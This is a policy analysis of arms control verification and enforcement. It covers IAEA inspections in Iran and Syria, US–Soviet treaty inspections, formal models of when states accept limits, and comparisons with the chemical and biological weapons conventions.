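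A government that accepts the protocol also declares its uranium mines, its centrifuge factories, research that uses no nuclear material, and the other buildings at its nuclear sites. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. With some restrictions, they can also take samples elsewhere in the country. They wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory can find particles of processed uranium left on those surfaces after the equipment is removed.

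Baker finds that inspectors depend mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look, and have no comparable method of their own. They contribute mainly by checking tips in person and reporting results that other governments can trust more than a foreign intelligence claim.

The evidence that the protocol works is encouraging but limited. Baker identifies only one country, Iran, that pursued a weapons programme while applying it. Inspectors asked for access to three suspected sites there, having learned of at least some of them from other governments, and found processed uranium at all three. But governments choose whether to accept the protocol, and those with something to hide have good reason to refuse, so the selection effect is strong. Even in countries that have accepted it, inspectors can take years to conclude that nothing is hidden. In 2021 they had not finished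 this assessment for 60 of the 132 countries with both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol. According to Lyman, the agency's head of safeguards conceded that the protocol could not guarantee that inspectors would discover all secret work.

Syria never accepted the protocol, and inspectors missed its reactor. Israel bombed the building, near Deir ez-Zor, in September 2007. Inspectors first saw the site the following year, after Syria had cleared it. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building had "very likely" been an undeclared reactor. Some of the evidence came from trade records. Syria had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that can shield people from radiation, and said it was for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping papers listed its purpose as acid filtration. Syria had also stopped the deliveries after the bombing. The board reported Syria to the Security Council,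 which took no action.

### Iran before and after the strikes

The IAEA learned of Iran's main secret sites from outside its own inspections. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group announced that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Once inspectors knew where to look, they made rapid progress. Their samples contained particles of highly enriched uranium, which the agency traced mostly to second-hand centrifuge parts from Pakistan. By November 2003 it had documented 18 years of undeclared work on centrifuges.

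Security Council sanctions followed. In 2015 Iran agreed with the Council's five permanent members and Germany to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, to limit its stockpile and its centrifuges, and to apply the Additional Protocol. In return, the other governments lifted many of their sanctions. The agreement also let inspectors monitor centrifuge manufacture and uranium mining, so a secret plant would have needed a secret supply of machines and ore.

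The United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Iran began to exceed them a year later. In 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and started enriching uranium to 60 per cent. Inspectors could still visit Iran's declared enrichment plants and measure its stockpile of enriched uranium, but they no longer had a complete record of its centrifuges, so nobody could be confident that it had no spare ones elsewhere.

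On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. Inspectors planned to visit the plant the next day, but Israel attacked before they could. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June and bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. By the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors.

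Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Its foreign minister accused the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, of "malign intent" for asking to see the bombed sites (Radio Farda's *آژانس*). Inspectors returned to some undamaged facilities later in 2025 (Qazinform's *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran*), but a new war began in February 2026. In June 2026 the agency said it was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities" in Iran (Ynetnews' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026)).

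In September 2026 the board reported Iran to the Security Council, and inspectors visited the Bushehr power station. They have had no access to other facilities, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. On 13 November the agency proposed that Iran let inspectors return in stages. By then nobody had verified the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent for 17 months, although the agency aims to detect any diversion of such material within one month. In July Grossi told Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, that the agency believed the stockpile was still at Iran's nuclear sites (*IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026)), but inspectors have not been able to check.

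Iran's case suggests that detection gives other governments information and time, and that the result depends on how they use them. Inspectors reported the move to 60 per cent enrichment as it happened, four years before the strikes. Governments had used earlier reports to pressure Iran and then to negotiate limits, but by 2026 the permanent members of the Security Council were divided. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that on 27 October 2026 Russia and China voted against even putting Grossi's briefing on the Council's agenda. The meeting went ahead because no country can veto a procedural vote.

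Enforcement also has to reward compliance. A government has less reason to keep complying if it loses sanctions relief while inspectors are confirming that it complies. The American withdrawal therefore damaged the 2015 agreement even though detection was working.

The strikes may have set back Iran's ability to make a bomb, but they also ended the inspections that could have measured by how much. They give other governments a reason to be wary of inspectors. In 1946, Stalin's government feared that inspections would provide a list of targets, and Iran's declared plants did become targets. Israel and the United States had their own intelligence, so the strikes do not show that inspectors helped choose the targets. But a government that expects an attack may still decide it is safer to keep its plants secret.

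### How the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other

The United States and the Soviet Union developed a different system for their own weapons. In the first agreements, of 1972, each side relied on satellites and other intelligence to count the other's missiles, because the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy. The two countries did not agree to regular inspections on each other's territory until the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) and its successor, New START, extended these inspections to long-range weapons.

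| Treaty | In force | What it restricted | What inspectors counted | Yearly inspections allowed to each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF | 1988–2019 | A ban on ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Missiles and launchers awaiting destruction, and later their absence | 20 at first, falling to 10; none after 2001 |
| START | 1994–2009 | Long-range missiles, bombers and the warheads attributed to them | Missiles, launchers and bombers, with checks on warhead numbers | Up to 28 |
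| New START | 2011–2026 | 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all | Launchers, bombers and the warheads on selected missiles | Up to 18 |

Missiles are much easier to account for than plutonium in a pipe because they are large, have serial numbers, and can be counted without measurement error. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations, and inspectors visited bases at short notice to check the lists. At three missile factories, teams of 30 inspectors lived near the site and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. Baker reports that New START dropped this practice because it was expensive and not very useful.

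Warheads are harder to count because they sit under a missile's nose cone. START mainly assigned a set number of warheads to each type of missile. Fifty missiles of a type assigned ten warheads counted as 500 warheads, even if some carried fewer. New START limited the warheads actually deployed, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains. The host country told inspectors how many warheads each missile at a base carried, and the inspectors picked one missile to check. The host could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without learning their design.

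Each side used all 18 of its inspections in the first year of New START, and the two exchanged 1,800 notifications about their forces, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. buzb.uz's *New START expires* gives totals of more than 300 inspections and 25,000 notifications. Those totals are consistent with close to the maximum of 36 inspections a year until March 2020. The two governments suspended visits that month because of the pandemic and never resumed them.

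In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START. According to TASS, the Russian state news agency, Russia objected to American demands for inspections when it could not carry out its own in the United States. Russia stopped sending data, and the United States did the same. Both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits, and they continued to notify each other of missile launches.

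Inspections had stopped almost six years before New START expired on 5 February 2026. The expiry removed the last binding limits on the US and Russian arsenals and the legal basis for resuming inspections. The two countries were not actively negotiating a replacement, according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026).

American officials could still judge Russian compliance after 2023, but with less confidence. They concluded that Russia had not gone far above the limits but "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" in 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* says this assessment relied on satellites and other national intelligence. Satellites can count silos and submarines reasonably well but are less suited to detecting extra warheads on existing missiles. Both countries could add hundreds of these warheads.

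The only allegation of serious secret cheating under these three treaties came in 2014, when the United States accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the INF Treaty. INF inspections had ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, so the evidence came from American intelligence. Baker tentatively considers American monitoring adequate, but the treaty still collapsed after Russia denied the charge and the United States withdrew in 2019.

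Rivals have an advantage over the IAEA in enforcing an agreement because each can answer a violation by building more weapons or leaving the treaty, without a Security Council vote. The threat of such a response probably discouraged large-scale cheating on long-range weapons, but it gave neither side a way to keep inspections going after relations broke down over Ukraine.

### Cheating that nobody found

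The record includes only the violations that were discovered, and most of the major ones were discovered for reasons unrelated to routine inspection. Iraq's programme came to light after the country lost a war, Iran's when exiles held a press conference, Syria's after Israel bombed its reactor, and Libya's when the government gave it up in a deal. A secret programme that no such event exposed might still be unknown.

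Baker gives two reasons to think there are few of these. A government that wants a bomb for deterrence or prestige has to let others know it has one, and a change of leadership often exposes old secrets. Both arguments are stronger for finished bombs than for small programmes that a government dropped after a few years, whose staff may have had little to reveal.

Cheating that inspections prevented is even harder to count. The IAEA expects the risk of early detection to deter states, but its safeguards glossary calls the effect "essentially non-quantifiable". The best indirect evidence is that Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all paid for secret facilities or smuggled equipment. Fear of inspectors may have kept them from using their declared plants instead. But declared plants often could not make what they needed. Neither Iraq nor Libya, for example, had a declared enrichment plant to divert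 material from.

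## Formal theories of when states can agree to limit a weapon

Inspection records cover only the agreements that governments reached. For most weapons they reached none, and political scientists have built formal models to explain why. They specify what each state wants, knows and can do, then derive mathematically what it would choose. The conclusions depend on these assumptions, so they need checking against real negotiations.

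### Enough transparency, but not too much

Two rivals that both arm often end up with the same balance of power at greater expense, so both would gain by agreeing not to. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom reach such agreements because inspections thorough enough to rule out cheating may also reveal how to defeat the inspected state in a war. They consider the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state could remove that fear by admitting enough inspectors.

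In their model, state B can arm in secret and state A wants to prevent it. A offers B concessions, such as lifting sanctions, for as long as B does not arm. B will keep the deal if it expects to lose at least as much from cheating as it would gain. Leaving out the discount that Coe and Vaynman apply to future gains, the condition is

[*p* + *t*(1 − *p*)] × *R* ≥ *pG* − *k*

Here *p* is the chance that a secret attempt produces the weapon within one period, *G* is the weapon's value to B, *k* is the cost of the attempt, *R* is the value of the concessions B would lose, and *t* is the chance that A detects an unfinished attempt. The expression in square brackets is the chance that the cheating is revealed, either because B succeeds and shows its new weapon or because A detects the work first.

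Suppose that *p* is 10 per cent, *G* is 100, *k* is 2 and *R* is 16. Cheating then brings B an average gain of 8, so the chance of exposure has to be at least one half, and *t* has to be at least 44 per cent. If better engineers raised B's chance of success to 15 per cent, *t* would have to be at least 78 per cent. A deal with a technically advanced state therefore needs closer monitoring. A complete ban also needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred warheads, because a few secret warheads change the balance more when the other side expects none.

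The minimum level of detection, *T*min, is what Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. They also identify a security requirement, which protects B. Inspectors at a military base may learn how to attack it, and the more they learn, the better A would do in a war. Beyond some level of openness, *T*max, A would gain more by attacking than by continuing to honour the deal. B expects this and refuses to open up that far. A deal that relies on inspection is therefore possible only if

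*T*min ≤ *T*max

If *T*max is 60 per cent in the example, the two states can make a deal when B's engineers are mediocre but not when they are good. If A can reach *T*min with its own satellites and spies, it doesn't need inspectors and the security requirement no longer matters. Coe and Vaynman get similar results when they extend the model so that both states can arm.

The physical form of the weapon affects both sides of the inequality. A ban on producing fissile material requires inspections at a few large plants that work slowly. A small team could turn that material into bombs quickly and pass the work off as tests of ordinary explosives, so a ban on this step would require more intrusive inspections at many military bases, which are more sensitive than the plants.

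In the model, the two states could always reach a deal if inspection revealed nothing of military use, even if B could build a decisive weapon quickly and A could respond only slowly. With perfect monitoring, A would learn of any cheating at once and respond just as it would have without a deal, so it would risk nothing by agreeing. But this result assumes that perfect monitoring is available to any state willing to open up completely. At a plant like Rokkasho, inspectors can have full access and still be unable to tell from the accounts whether a bomb's worth of plutonium is missing. The model also leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that frequent false alarms would make deals harder to sustain, because A might punish B even when B was complying.

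### The INF Treaty and Iraq

The negotiations over the INF Treaty first failed and then met both requirements. The missiles were on launchers that could move at night, so satellites could not verify a ban. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have given Soviet inspectors access to stealth technology and sensitive factories.

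From 1986 the Americans proposed narrower inspections, with access to only one production facility. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. In the model, this raised *T*max, because each side could accept inspection without exposing its other weapons. American officials knew that some violations might go undetected but thought the risk acceptable. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals had opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence.

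In Iraq between 1990 and 2003, inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have put Saddam Hussein at risk. Even after the Gulf War, American intelligence learned of parts of Iraq's weapons work only when his son-in-law defected, so the inspections would have had to be very intrusive. But the United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams. Inspectors wanted to enter his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work and were also where he lived, and to question the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also guarded him.

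In captured recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites that raised this concern. American officials took the obstruction as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons, although it had suspended its programmes by 1996.

The recordings are unusually direct evidence that Saddam feared inspection for the reason the model gives. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that there would have been no war without this fear, but that is less certain. Iraq planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended, so inspections would have had to continue indefinitely. If the United States also wanted Saddam gone for other reasons, proof that he had disarmed might not have prevented the war.

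Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could reveal any serious cheating. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military work, and checking them required inspectors. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed what its naval minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". It feared the effect on its ally France, which relied on a British promise of help against Germany. A state may therefore resist inspection even when it does not fear attack by the inspectors' governments.

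Coe and Vaynman chose these cases to cover different periods and weapons. The arms races in these cases account for about 40 per cent of world military spending over two centuries. This figure does not measure how much of that spending an agreement could have saved if inspection had been safer.

The model also assumes that both states would take any deal that left them better off. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that states must have this willingness before they can reach a deal. Even when both sides would benefit, each may prefer to wait for the best possible terms. Vaynman has since added domestic politics to the explanation. Her new book argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make agreement between adversaries possible, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). A new Soviet leadership came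 to power in 1985, between the failed and successful rounds of the INF talks, so that case fits her newer argument as well as the older one.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspectorate could ease the conflict between transparency and security by reporting only whether a state is complying. The IAEA comes close to this, but the inspected state has to trust that no foreign intelligence service has recruited the inspectors. To limit the security risk, the negotiators of the 2015 agreement with Iran had inspectors closely monitor civilian plants but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Easy access to those bases would have helped an enemy choose targets.

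### Two leading powers that restrain everyone else

Unlike the INF Treaty, the NPT mostly restrains countries other than the superpowers, and someone has to stop those that still want a bomb. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman combine two common views of the NPT, as a bargain in which most states give up the bomb because they prefer a world where few have it, and as a cartel through which the superpowers protect their position. They argue that neither view is sufficient alone. Some states would want a bomb whatever others did. The superpowers have to coerce these states, but have the resources to do so only if most others comply willingly.

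A simplified version of the argument uses three quantities. If *m* states hold out, each costs *c* to coerce, and stopping them all is worth *b* to each superpower, then two superpowers that split the cost will find it worthwhile when

*mc*/2 ≤ *b*

Suppose the benefit to each superpower, *b*, is 50 and the burden of coercing each holdout, *c*, is 10. Coercing eight holdouts would be a burden of 80, which is more than one superpower would gain, but two could take on 40 each. With twelve holdouts, each superpower would have to take on 60, so they would give up even if they could act together.

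In practice, each superpower mainly restrained its own clients from acquiring nuclear weapons, since it had the most influence over them. The United States did this with Taiwan and South Korea. Each superpower also needed to know that the other was doing the same. If the United States had denied its clients nuclear weapons while the Soviet Union supplied its own, the American side would have become weaker relative to the Soviet side.

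Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on cases in which states failed to join the treaty or broke its rules, and found that the superpowers reacted broadly as predicted. They conclude that the system substantially reduced proliferation, but they infer this from their theory and did not measure it.

They trace the collusion to the trouble France and China caused their allies after acquiring the bomb. The historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts this in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), a collection of reviews. He thinks the Soviet Union worried far more about Germany than about China, and that the superpowers cooperated mainly because each could by then destroy the other. If Nuti is right, the leading powers' shared interest in stopping proliferation grew out of their own arms race, and other pairs of rivals may not develop it.

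The most serious objection to the theory is that the system survived the collapse of the Soviet Union. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland argue in *A subtle call to greatness* that the end of the Cold War greatly strengthened the American campaign against proliferation. During the Cold War, a state under pressure from one superpower could turn to the other, but after 1991 holdouts had fewer alternatives.

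The formula can accommodate this if *c* depends on whether a holdout has a protector. Suppose the cost of coercing each of the eight holdouts falls from 10 to 5 once no rival power shelters them. The total cost falls to 40, which is less than a single superpower's benefit of 50, so it can coerce them alone. On this reading, holdouts can lose their protectors when two superpowers collude or when one dominates. The theory now fits both periods, but that also makes it harder to disprove.

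Both versions imply that proliferation is harder to control when several great powers compete. In Maddux and Macdonald's collection, the political scientist Julia Macdonald asked whether China would cooperate with the United States as the Soviet Union had, and what would happen if Washington could no longer bear the cost. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, expects competition between great powers to speed up proliferation. She describes a market of suppliers, buyers and "thwarters", the powers that block sales. Buyers have few alternatives when suppliers form a cartel, but competing suppliers are less willing to refuse a sale because they fear losing customers and influence to each other. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition?*, argue that American policy against proliferation is already becoming less effective.

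Rivals can still cooperate, as the NPT negotiations showed. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) argues that such cooperation would still serve the interests of the United States, Russia and China. But Russia and China's votes over Iran in 2026 suggest that a shared interest in preventing proliferation may not be enough to secure cooperation when a great power also wants to protect a partner or oppose its rival.

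### Telling military from civilian uses

Nearly all weapons are related to some civilian technology, so calling a technology dual-use is little help in predicting whether states can control it. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two measures instead. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian activity. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how fast they can convert it between civilian and military use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which depends partly on how cheap it is.

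Poor distinguishability raises *T*min, because inspectors have to look more closely to recognise a violation. High integration lowers *T*max, because an inspector who examines a widely used technology also learns about other weapons and products that use it. Vaynman and Volpe call the worst case, a technology that is both hard to distinguish and highly integrated, the "dead zone".

| | Few uses | Many uses |
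|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Best prospects: long-range missiles after 1970, early satellites (2 episodes) | Inspection is risky but often unnecessary: warships, aircraft, artillery (16 episodes) |
| Hard to distinguish | Inspection has to be intrusive but is tolerable: nuclear technology, chemical weapons (6 episodes) | Dead zone: cyber weapons, recent drones, space technology after 1970 (5 episodes) |

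The low distinguishability of nuclear technology makes limits harder to agree on, because the same enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or material for bombs. Its low integration helps, since the technology has few uses and usually occupies separate sites. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal industrial secrets about reactors, but they did not claim that inspections would endanger West Germany's wider defences. They also thought inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would give it less reason to attack.

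To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons in the modern era. Some changed category over time, which gave 29 episodes. The researchers rated each episode high or low on both measurements, then studied whether governments had reached agreements, how they verified them, and what negotiators said about the obstacles.

Their best evidence comes from space weapons. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell Soviet scientific satellites from weapons fairly easily, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit without any inspections. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armies and businesses depended on satellites. Between 1978 and 1989 the superpowers tried and failed three times to limit anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted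 to include the American space shuttle, which the United States regarded as civilian. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections might expose sensitive information.

In the same period, the two governments signed missile agreements in 1979 and 1987, so poor relations alone cannot explain why the space talks failed. The two sides may also have wanted anti-satellite weapons more than the missiles they gave up.

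The evidence for the theory as a whole is weaker than 29 episodes might suggest. Only two episodes fall in the most favourable category and five in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe did the technology ratings themselves, and some were matters of judgement. One dead-zone technology, modern biotechnology, is covered by the Biological Weapons Convention. They count this case as support for the theory because the treaty has serious verification problems. That is reasonable, but it means either a failed negotiation or a weak treaty can confirm the prediction.

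The United States and the Soviet Union failed to limit long-range missiles in 1964 but succeeded in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe, writing later, think the missiles had become easier to tell apart from space rockets. In the early 1960s both countries used similar rockets and launch pads for space flight and nuclear attack. Later they put missiles in underground silos, while space rockets grew larger and stayed at well-known launch centres. A 1971 American intelligence estimate mentions these differences, which supports the newer explanation, but analysts still needed satellites to see them. Better satellites and more recognisable missiles both allowed the United States to drop its demand for inspections.

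Ambiguity about a violation can sometimes help to end it. Pauly (2021), in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, points out that a government caught working on dual-use technology can claim that the work was always peaceful. It is then more likely to give in to pressure, because it can stop without admitting that it broke its word. Clearer evidence of a violation might make retreat more humiliating and therefore less likely.

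Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone, because armies and businesses will both use AI widely, and telling military from civilian systems would require access to their inner workings. They suggest regulating how states use such technologies instead of which ones they possess, although other states could then respond only after the harm was done. Their prediction goes beyond what they tested, because they describe AI as an enabling technology. They left such technologies, and components such as microprocessors, out of their data because states had little reason to limit them.

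### When one participant can undo the work of the rest

The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), compares international problems by how countries' efforts combine. If country *i* contributes *x*ᵢ, the result may depend on

- the sum of all contributions, *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ, as with cuts in greenhouse gases;
- the best single effort, max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), as with deflecting an asteroid; or
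- the weakest effort, min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), as with eradicating a disease.

Suppose nine countries contribute 10 each and a tenth country contributes 2. The sum is 92, the best effort is 10 and the weakest effort is 2. If one of the nine doubles its contribution, the sum rises to 102 and the best effort to 20, but the weakest effort is still 2.

When the outcome depends on the total effort of all countries, each is tempted to leave the work to others. When it depends on the largest single effort, one capable country may benefit enough to do the job alone. When it depends on the weakest effort, the others have to help or pressure the country that is doing least. Smallpox could have spread again from any country where it survived, so richer countries had good reason to help pay for vaccination in poorer ones.

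Nuclear control includes all three types. Finding a secret plant depends largely on the best effort, since a single informant or intelligence agency can expose it to everyone. Sanctions depend more on the sum of efforts, because they do more damage as more trading partners join. Preventing the theft of fissile material depends on the weakest effort, because a thief can look for the worst-guarded store. Export controls have a similar weakness, because a buyer refused by most suppliers can go to one that will sell, as Libya did with the Khan network.

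The spread of nuclear weapons is only partly a weakest-participant problem. North Korea's bomb made the world more dangerous, but restraint by Japan or Brazil still has value. Other technologies come closer to the pure form because one failure can cause most of the possible harm, for example if a single actor can release a contagious disease or publish a dangerous design that others can copy. The number of capable actors then matters a great deal, because each additional one makes it more likely that the weakest effort will be too low.

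### Conditions for control

Together, the models suggest six conditions that favour control. Not all are strictly necessary, since strength in one can compensate for weakness in another. For instance, military uses of nuclear technology are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, but nuclear plants are few enough and separate enough for inspectors to examine closely.

1. Few capable actors: few enough states, firms or people can produce the weapon for governments to monitor all of them and coerce those that refuse to stop.
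2. A chokepoint: production requires an input that suppliers can withhold and inspectors can trace.
3. Distinguishable use: an observer can tell prohibited work from permitted work before the weapon is ready.
4. Tolerable inspection: whatever checks remain necessary do not reveal so much about a state's defences, government or industry that it would rather have no agreement.
5. Shared interest of the leading powers: they want to stop the weapon's spread more than they want to help their own clients or hurt a rival, so holdouts cannot find a protector.
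6. Enforcement: a violator expects to lose more than it could gain, and a state that complies can count on keeping its rewards.

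## Comparison with chemical weapons, biological weapons, landmines and ozone-depleting chemicals

These six conditions come partly from the nuclear record, so that record is not a fair test of them. A better test is a structured comparison, which involves asking the same questions about several cases that are alike in one respect and differ in others. Here, each case has a multilateral treaty, open to every state, that bans or limits a technology. The technologies differ, as do the treaties' arrangements for inspecting members, punishing violators and rewarding states that join.

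In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) looked for lessons for AI agreements in nuclear, chemical and biological agreements and in a group that coordinates export controls. They concluded that verification is essential, largely because inspectors strengthened the nuclear and chemical treaties while the biological treaty suffered without them. The agreements on landmines and ozone-depleting chemicals, which they did not study, complicate that conclusion.

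### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons. Unlike the NPT, it applies the same rules to every member. It defines chemical weapons by purpose as well as by lists of substances, so chlorine is legal for treating water but banned as a weapon.

Governments declare their chemical weapons and the industrial plants that handle listed chemicals, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check. A member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory at short notice, and the inspected member cannot refuse. Wasil and colleagues note that the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop such an inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. That takes 31 votes, whereas a single permanent member can block a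 decision of the UN Security Council.

On paper, challenge inspection is the strongest inspection power in any of the five cases, but no government used it in the treaty's first 25 years. A government that requests an inspection has to reveal some of its intelligence, and it looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing.

The destruction of declared stocks went much better. On 7 July 2023 the United States destroyed its last declared chemical weapon at a plant in Kentucky, and no other member had any declared stocks left. The OPCW (2023) put the total destroyed under its supervision since 1997 at 72,304 tonnes, of which only 358 tonnes were destroyed in the final year (OPCW, 2024). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* reports that Russia had declared roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, so these two countries held almost all of the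 declared stocks.

Some of this would have happened without the treaty. Congress ordered the destruction of older American chemical weapons in 1985, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy most of their stocks. The treaty extended the obligation to countries with smaller stocks, such as India and Albania, and gave all of them an independent check on one another.

Verified destruction shows that a government's declared weapons no longer exist, but much less about whether it has others. If Russia had held back 0.1 per cent of its stock, it would still have 40 tonnes, and a few milligrams of nerve agent can kill a person. The OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that Russia's declared stock had been destroyed. Less than six months later, in March 2018, a former Russian spy and his daughter were poisoned in Salisbury, England, with Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed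 by Soviet chemists. Russia denies responsibility. The British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* blames Russia for the death of Dawn Sturgess later in 2018 and for the Novichok poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. The Salisbury attack also exposed a gap in the treaty's lists of chemicals, and members added Novichok agents only in 2019.

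Syria shows how much the result depends on the leading powers. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat to bomb it. The United States and Russia agreed on a timetable for disarming it, and within a year Syria had shipped out about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. But its forces kept using chemical weapons, and Russia used its veto in the Security Council to protect the government. In 2018 members of the OPCW, which oversees the treaty, voted 82 to 24 to let its investigators name the culprits, a decision the Council could not block. Members suspended Syria's rights in 2021, but this did little to hold anyone accountable.

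President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. In August 2026, the new Syrian government and OPCW staff destroyed another 42 munitions left from Assad's programme, three years after the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile. OPCW members have since restored Syria's rights. As with Iraq's nuclear programme, changed political circumstances gave inspectors access that their legal powers had not.

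The treaty has therefore removed the large arsenals that armies would need to use gas across a battlefield, but it has not reliably prevented attacks that need only small quantities. Britain also accuses Russia of systematically using riot-control agents and other toxic chemicals in Ukraine. OPCW officials did not open a formal inspection into earlier allegations of this kind because they thought the evidence was insufficient.

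### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans a whole category of weapons but provides no inspectors. Members can take a complaint to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. Since 1987 they have also agreed to submit yearly reports on their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but nobody verifies the reports. A support unit with three full-time staff handles administration, compared with about 500 people at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

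The Soviet Union ran the largest known violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, even though it was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official documents. Its Biopreparat organisation employed more than 50,000 people between 1973 and 1991. They produced anthrax and smallpox in large quantities and prepared some agents for delivery by long-range missile. An anthrax leak killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the site.

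Western governments learned the programme's scale from defectors, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. Wasil and colleagues attribute the failure to detect Biopreparat to the lack of verification. A visit in January 1991 gives some support to that view. American and British experts went to four Biopreparat sites and left convinced that the work was for weapons, although their hosts denied it. But the experts already had Pasechnik's account and knew which sites to ask for. Inspectors limited to declared laboratories might have found only vaccine research, much as inspectors in Iraq found only declared nuclear material.

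Members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol in 1995 that would have added declarations and visits. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001, according to Whitehair and Brugger. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, objected mainly that the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk, according to the State Department's *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (International Information Programs, 2001).

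In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the United States thought the protocol didn't reveal enough to detect cheating, yet still revealed more than an inspected country could accept. Growing a pathogen for a vaccine takes much the same equipment as growing it for a weapon, and a drug company keeps valuable secrets in the same building as that equipment.

Most of the other negotiating governments presumably thought imperfect checks were better than none. *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*, by Pearson, Dando and Sims, reports that more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states had just spoken in favour of using the draft as the basis for a decision. Critics of the negotiations replied that the talks would have stalled even without the American rejection, because some states were withholding agreement to weaken the treaty.

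Verification returned to the agenda only in 2022, when members set up a working group on strengthening the treaty. The group decides by consensus. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of reports by the independent observer Richard Guthrie, delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft report at least informally after the group's session in August 2026, but they can reopen any paragraph until they adopt the whole text. They still disagreed about export restrictions, the use of consensus in any new bodies, and whether verification arrangements could be legally binding. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States also resisted several passages.

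The group scheduled its last session for 7–11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. The draft would set up one body to advise on science and another to promote cooperation, and a further working group would continue discussing verification. Even full agreement would not create a body of inspectors.

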